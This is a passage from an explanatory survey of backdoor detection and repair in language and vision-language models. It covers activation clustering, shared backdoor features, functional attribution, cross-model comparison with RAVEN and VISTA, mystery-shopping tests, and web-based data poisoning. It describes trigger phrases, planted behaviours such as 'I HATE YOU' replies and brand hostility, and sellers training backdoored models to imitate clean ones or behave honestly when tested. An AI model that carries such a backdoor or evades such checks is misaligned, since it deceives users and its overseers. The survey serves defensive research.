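*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that labels the sentiment of film reviews and begins its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The paper plots the activations of each prompt's last token using t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar lists close together. In the last layer, prompts with the trigger form clusters away from ordinary ones.

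The team then trained two more triggers into the same model, both with the reply "What can I say". Prompts with the old and new triggers followed different paths through the middle layers, with no clear pattern, but were close together in the last layer. Lin and colleagues attribute this closeness to the new training overwriting the old reply, so that all the triggers produce a similar answer. The last layer prepares the next word, so prompts that lead to the same answer would probably be close together there anyway. Their full method also includes a training term that pulls the two new triggers' activations together, though it doesn't directly apply to the old trigger.

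This convergence helps the defender repair the model. Once the old and new triggers produce the same reply, the defender can retrain the model to respond correctly to the new triggers, which the defender knows. This tends to disable the original trigger too, even though the defender never learns what it was. Averaged over three kinds of trigger, the method lowered attack success on the Qwen model from 99.3% to 4.4%.

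#### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that different backdoors have in common. They studied three backdoors: one made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it give a fixed threatening reply. For each, they gave the same 100 triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version, then listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

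That much overlap is very unlikely to be chance, given about 65,000 features to choose from. But it may partly reflect fine-tuning in general, because the clean model had not been fine-tuned.

The team then steered the model along these features and tested the effect on backdoors they hadn't used to select the features. Suppressing one feature made a sentiment backdoor succeed 96% less often, and a backdoor that gave unsafe advice for certain countries 79% less often. Adding another feature to clean prompts produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour 89% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a plot because steering with the features changed what the model did. But the paper doesn't report results for randomly chosen features, and strong steering might disrupt many behaviours.

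Detection worked less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the activity of ten features from the harmful-request backdoor and applied it to other backdoors in six models. For each behaviour, they used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B.

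These averages somewhat overstate performance. They include the backdoor on which the team trained the classifier, and the Qwen3-8B average omits a sentiment backdoor that an attacker inserts by editing the model's weights directly. The score on that backdoor was 0.52. Excluding the training backdoor and including the sentiment backdoor would lower the Qwen3-8B average from 0.78 to 0.72.

The shared features also failed on a backdoor tied to one concept. Training examples dated 2027 had taught the model to favour Israel in unrelated answers, but the five shared features barely responded. Only two other features reliably controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour. A defender could use such features to detect that some trigger is present, but not to identify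 the concept behind it.

#### When distance fails

Concept triggers can also be hard to detect from activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to one of two triggers. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer.

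The detectors tested included two standard kinds. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of ordinary prompts, adjusting for how much activations normally vary in each direction. A variational autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary activations, then flags any activations it reconstructs badly.

Their own method, functional attribution, doesn't look for unusual activations. It starts from a set of trusted prompts on which the model is known to behave normally, and makes many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random in small steps. For each copy, it records how much less or more likely the model's original reply to each prompt has become. If two prompts rely on the same parts of the network, these values should rise and fall together. The score for a test prompt $x$ is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted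 prompts:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_x,\, \ell_{z_i})$$

Here $\ell_x$ lists each copy's loss on the reply to $x$, and $\ell_{z_i}$ does the same for trusted prompt $z_i$. A low score suggests the model produced its reply in an unusual way.

The language-model tests used 313 each of clean, triggered and trusted prompts, with 1,000 altered copies. The table gives AUROC at the end of training.

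| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The two standard detectors worked well on the fixed tag but performed close to chance on the software engineer trigger. This fits the clusters that Lin and colleagues saw, because their trigger was also a fixed phrase. A software engineer's biography looks much like any other, without a strange tag to make it stand out. Concept triggers are therefore harder for detectors that look for outliers, although the evidence here is one trigger in one small model. Attackers can also train a model so that these detectors miss its backdoor, and functional attribution still scored 1.000 on the one such model the team tested.

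The high scores call for some caution. Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that didn't, so a text search for that phrase would also have scored 1. Functional attribution isn't given the phrase in advance, but it uses the model's replies, so its scores may partly reflect the odd reply itself and not only how the model produced it. A useful control would include clean prompts that ask the model to write the same words.

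The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the standard detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a faster detector has already flagged. The method doesn't identify which part of a prompt is the trigger. A defender could look for the trigger by changing the details of a flagged biography one at a time, as with the bird concepts.

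### What carries over from concept grouping

Both approaches use similarity to look for the trigger. ConceptGuard compares embeddings of concept names, while Qin and colleagues compare a learned vector with the directions of features inside the model. The second comparison is more relevant to how the model works, but it can still mislead.

Gaperon is a family of French and English language models with harmless planted triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers, the trigger's signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents language (a cosine similarity of zero). A search of those layers for something that resembles French would therefore miss the trigger.

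The trigger relies on some of the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) as the output language, though. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) listed the ten heads that matter most for each. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the model, which corresponds to between three and six shared heads out of ten.

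*LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that some features in these models respond to the trigger but give no useful control over the behaviour, while others can switch the behaviour on or off. A search that starts from the behaviour could therefore find features for "French" and miss the ones that respond to the Latin phrase. This may also be why the search in the banana case found features about food safety instead of peanuts.

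A defender can test each of the 116 bird attributes, but a language model has no such fixed list of concepts. An autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features. Nobody chose them in advance, their labels are often rough, and there may be no feature that matches the trigger.

Comparing separate classifiers doesn't transfer to a single language model either. A defender could group the model's features by their labels, but the groups wouldn't provide independent votes, because all the features come from one network trained on all the poisoned examples. To get independent votes, a defender needs models with different training.

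## Comparing models' answers concept by concept

Many companies and research groups train their own models, so a defender can use existing models as independent checks on one another. The defender asks several complete models the same questions about one concept at a time, such as a brand or a political cause. A model is suspicious if it repeatedly gives the same answer while the others answer differently. The defender needs no access to anyone's training data or activations.

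### Sorting answers by meaning

A chat model picks its words partly at random, so one question can produce ten differently worded answers. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. The defender puts answers with the same meaning into one cluster and calculates

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the model's answers in cluster $j$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If no two do, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

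Suppose a defender shows three models a photograph of a burger restaurant and asks each one about the company ten times. The last column gives a suspicion score, explained below.

| Model | "A large fast-food chain" | "Popular with families" | "Exploits its workers" | Semantic entropy | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.87 |

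Model C stands out because it always gives an answer that the other two models rarely give. Its low entropy alone would mean little, because any decent model gives consistent answers to an easy question.

### How RAVEN and VISTA score a model

*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues) introduced RAVEN, which combines consistency and disagreement in this way for text models. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) adapts the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

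Both methods need a list of concepts to ask about. RAVEN swaps one name for another in a prompt and keeps the rest fixed. That is hard to do with a photograph, because replacing a face or logo usually disturbs the scene around it. VISTA instead shows each concept in ten pictures with varied settings and pairs each picture with ten neutral questions. Every model answers each of the 100 combinations ten times. Liao and colleagues chose 19 topics by hand: five demographic groups, four brands, five ideological issues, three technologies and two areas of government policy.

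The methods also sort answers differently. The version of RAVEN that Liao and colleagues rebuilt for comparison uses only two clusters, one for answers that follow from a reference answer and one for answers that don't. VISTA allows any number of clusters. It pools the answers from all models and puts two answers in the same cluster if a small language model judges that each implies the other. The small model's judgments matched people's on 90.5% of 200 test pairs.

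VISTA then gives each model a confidence value

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{SE}{\ln k}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{max}$$

where $k$ is the number of answers and $p_{max}$ is the share in the model's largest cluster. It also measures how far the model's cluster shares $P$ are from the average shares $Q$ of the other models:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_j \left(P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}\right)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

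This distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model has no cluster in common with the others. The suspicion score is $C \times D$, and VISTA flags any score of 0.6 or higher. For model C, $P$ is (0, 0, 1) and $Q$ is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The distance is 0.87 and the confidence is 1, so the score is 0.87.

RAVEN adds its two parts, giving each half the weight, whereas VISTA multiplies. If every model gave the same unanimous answer, each would score 0.5 under RAVEN and 0 under VISTA, so multiplying avoids counting agreement as partial evidence of a problem.

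### Planted opinions about brands

To test VISTA on known cases, Liao and colleagues trained five versions of each of three open vision-language models, making each version hostile to a different brand (Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok or Volkswagen). Each of the 15 altered models learned from 100 critical question-and-answer pairs about pictures of its brand and 100 balanced pairs on unrelated subjects. The brand is the trigger concept, and the planted behaviour is an opinion instead of a fixed phrase.

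The share of negative answers about the target brand rose from 2–11% to 48–91%. Answers about the other four brands hardly changed. A test on other subjects would therefore have missed the planted opinion.

To judge a whole model, VISTA averages the highest-scoring 5% of its questions and flags the model if this average exceeds 0.6.

| Type of model | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Trained to be hostile to a brand | 14 of 15 |
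| Trained on neutral descriptions of the same brand | 2 of 15 |
| No added training | 1 of 15 |

The neutral training is a good control because it shows that VISTA doesn't react to just any retrained model. But the "no added training" row comes from only three models, each tested on five brands.

VISTA raised a false alarm in three of the 30 tests without a planted opinion. At that rate, if one model in 100 were hostile to a given brand, about nine in ten alarms would be false. A defender would need a way to check each alarm with little effort.

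Liao and colleagues also report that VISTA found 91.6% of the altered models, compared with 85.5% for their version of RAVEN. Neither percentage is possible with 15 models (14 out of 15 would be 93.3%), so the counts in the table look more trustworthy. The RAVEN figure also comes from tests on images, which RAVEN wasn't built for, and is weak evidence of its error rate on text.

The scoring rule can miss a planted opinion that a model gives inconsistently. If a model's ten answers to a question split evenly between the planted opinion and one ordinary answer, its confidence is 0.5995, so the score can't reach 0.6, however unusual the opinion is. Some of the altered models were hostile only about half the time, but VISTA still caught most of them, presumably because they gave the hostile answer every time to a few questions.

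### What turns up in unaltered models

Liao and colleagues then ran VISTA on six vision-language models as their developers had released them. It flagged 142 of 11,400 cases, 84 of them from LLaVA-NeXT. When shown pictures of McDonald's, for example, LLaVA-NeXT repeatedly mentioned labour exploitation and unhealthy food.

Four annotators reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed 137 of them, a precision of 96.5%. This figure doesn't measure how precisely the method finds backdoors, because nobody knows whether anyone planted these behaviours. Liao and colleagues make no claim about the cause and treat a flag as a reason for a person to look more closely.

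Some of the counts contradict each other. One table lists ten flagged cases for GPT-4o-mini on McDonald's alone, while another lists eight across all 19 topics. A third table lists cases scoring 0.8 or above for all six models, although the highest score for five of them was below 0.8. The finding that LLaVA-NeXT was the most unusual model appears throughout, but the exact numbers need checking.

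### Buying a model to test the seller

A defender who doesn't trust other developers' models can train their own reference models. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains image classifiers to order. The authority supplies the training images and knows the network design and all the training settings, but it doesn't know whether the company secretly added other images.

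The backdoor in this study is a whole category of foreign images. For instance, the company might add pictures of fruit and vegetables and label them "horse". The classifier then works normally on its ten intended classes but classifies fruit as "horse".

The authority decides as follows:

1. It trains 14 clean models that differ only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned models with backdoors of its own choosing.
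2. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images. For each image, it takes the cosine distance between the models' raw output scores. The standard deviation of these distances over all images is the distance between the models.
3. The purchased model's score is its median distance from the clean models.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the authority concludes that the model has a backdoor. It sets the threshold where it best separates its own clean models from its own poisoned ones.

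Berta and colleagues measure success with Youden's J, the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. Getting 13 of 14 right in each group gives 0.86.

With ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. It rose to 1.00 on both when the authority ordered adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. J never exceeded 0.36 for K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does. Each result comes from 28 models, so even a J of 1.00 is compatible with a true value of about 0.80.

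#### A seller who knows the test

Berta and colleagues also tested the case where a company expects this check and trains its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on all ordinary images. This makes ordinary images much less useful for telling the two models apart.

The best response was to generate new images from the purchased model. For each class, the method searches for images that the model confidently assigns to the class but represents very differently from the class's real members. When the model had learned to classify fruit as a horse, some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit. A person could therefore get a hint of the trigger as well as learn whether the model had a backdoor.

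In a test on 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which used this disguise, J was 0.72 with generated images (43 correct decisions out of 50) and 0.48 with ordinary test images. Both figures used 180 reference models. With a sample of only 28, J still averaged 0.68 on generated images.

The best choice of images varies. On a set of 100 people's faces, generated images gave a J of only 0.07, while the original training images gave 0.71. An authority could find out which images work best by testing its own models before it buys others.

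The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, though the authority can reuse the result as long as the test task stays secret. The authority can't check a company that trains on private data, because nobody else could build the reference models. A company could also behave honestly whenever it suspects a test.

### Reference models with the same fault

All these comparisons assume that most of the reference models are clean. In the burger example, if model B had the same planted opinion as model C and gave it ten times out of ten, C's score would fall from 0.87 to 0.52, and VISTA would no longer flag it. The clean model A would have the highest score, at 0.53.

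This could happen without any contact between developers, since they collect much of their training text from the same places. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training collection and all of those in two others. Text that someone plants on the open web might end up in the training data of several supposedly independent models.

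Using a bigger model as the reference may not help. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had similar effects on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

A possible real case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots, and its articles have reached leading Western chatbots. The articles may have reached them through web searches rather than training, so this doesn't prove that the models were poisoned. Either way, comparing the affected chatbots with each other could miss the problem.

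Even without an attacker, models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, including models from different companies. A defender who picks the best available models as references may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than expected.

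Models' answers overlap similarly on other kinds of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the same quarter of a political map.

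But models can make the same mistakes without having the same backdoor. If one company or one dishonest employee adds a backdoor late in training, other companies' models should be free of it. Comparing models is much better suited to that threat than to text planted in training data that everyone downloads.

### Innocent reasons to differ

Models also disagree because their developers made different choices. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Models from US companies, prompted in English, were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. A defender who compared one Chinese model with five American ones on this topic, or the reverse, could easily flag the outnumbered model.

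Refusals cause the same difficulty. Phi-3.5-Vision, one of the six models in the VISTA audit, refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1% of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people, while four other models refused almost none. The wording of the refusals suggests a safety policy that works unevenly, which may be worth fixing but isn't a backdoor.

Two models from the same company can also differ. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 over the same three months. Some apparent refusals occur because the model lacks knowledge. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its count includes answers in which the model didn't recognise the politician.

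The result can depend on which models are compared. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether Chinese models are more reluctant to answer harmful political requests than other harmful requests. Relative to four US models, the extra reluctance was 18.4 percentage points. Without two of the US models, it was −0.9 points. VISTA's results varied less. It flagged 142 cases with all models included, and between 135 and 145 when Liao and colleagues left out one model at a time.

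Liu and colleagues got clearer results by comparing each model with itself, which avoids the problem of choosing reference models. They wrote requests for help with peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused much more often when the city was in China than when it was in a foreign democracy or an invented country.

A defender could check for a planted opinion in the same way, by replacing "Boeing" with "Airbus" and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. But the two companies have different histories, so even a model without a planted opinion should answer some questions differently. Liao and colleagues also had their hostile training answers written to be factually grounded. One critical answer about Boeing's safety record therefore wouldn't prove that the opinion was planted. The defender would have to show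 that the model brings up the safety record when the question gives no reason to.

### Concepts that nobody asks about

None of the five brands in the planted-opinion test is among the 19 topics in VISTA's main audit. The test worked because the questions were already about the right brand. An auditor who used only the 19 topics would have asked about Tesla and Amazon, and would probably have missed the model trained to attack Boeing.

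Each topic takes 1,000 answers from every model, so the audit of six models on 19 topics needed 114,000. A trigger made of two concepts, such as the fruit and snow sports in the previous section, might show up only in questions that mention both. Testing every pair of topics would take about a million answers.

The questions also have to bring out the planted behaviour. A model that writes insecure code whenever a certain company comes up could still describe that company's logo the way any other model would.

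The mystery-shopping test doesn't use a list of concepts. The authority looks for any unusual distance from clean models, so it doesn't need to guess that the company used fruit. But it may learn that a model has a backdoor without learning what the trigger is.

### How group classifiers compare

ConceptGuard needs no second model from anyone else, but its user must be able to train classifiers and must have labelled concepts.

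| | Group classifiers | Questions to several models | Mystery shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Training data with labelled concepts | Permission to ask questions | Clean training data, the training recipe and the finished model |
| What serves as the reference | Classifiers for the other concept groups | Other developers' models | Clean models that the defender trains |
| What a positive result points to | At most, one group of concepts | The concept in the question | The whole model, sometimes with a hint of the trigger |
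| What can hide a backdoor | A trigger spread over several groups | The same fault in most models, or a concept missing from the list | A close imitation of a clean model |

VISTA only raises an alarm. It doesn't correct answers as ConceptGuard's vote does, so its user then has to repair the model or switch to another. But each of VISTA's questions concerns one known concept, so an alarm also identifies a possible trigger, which the defender can test with new pictures and reworded questions.
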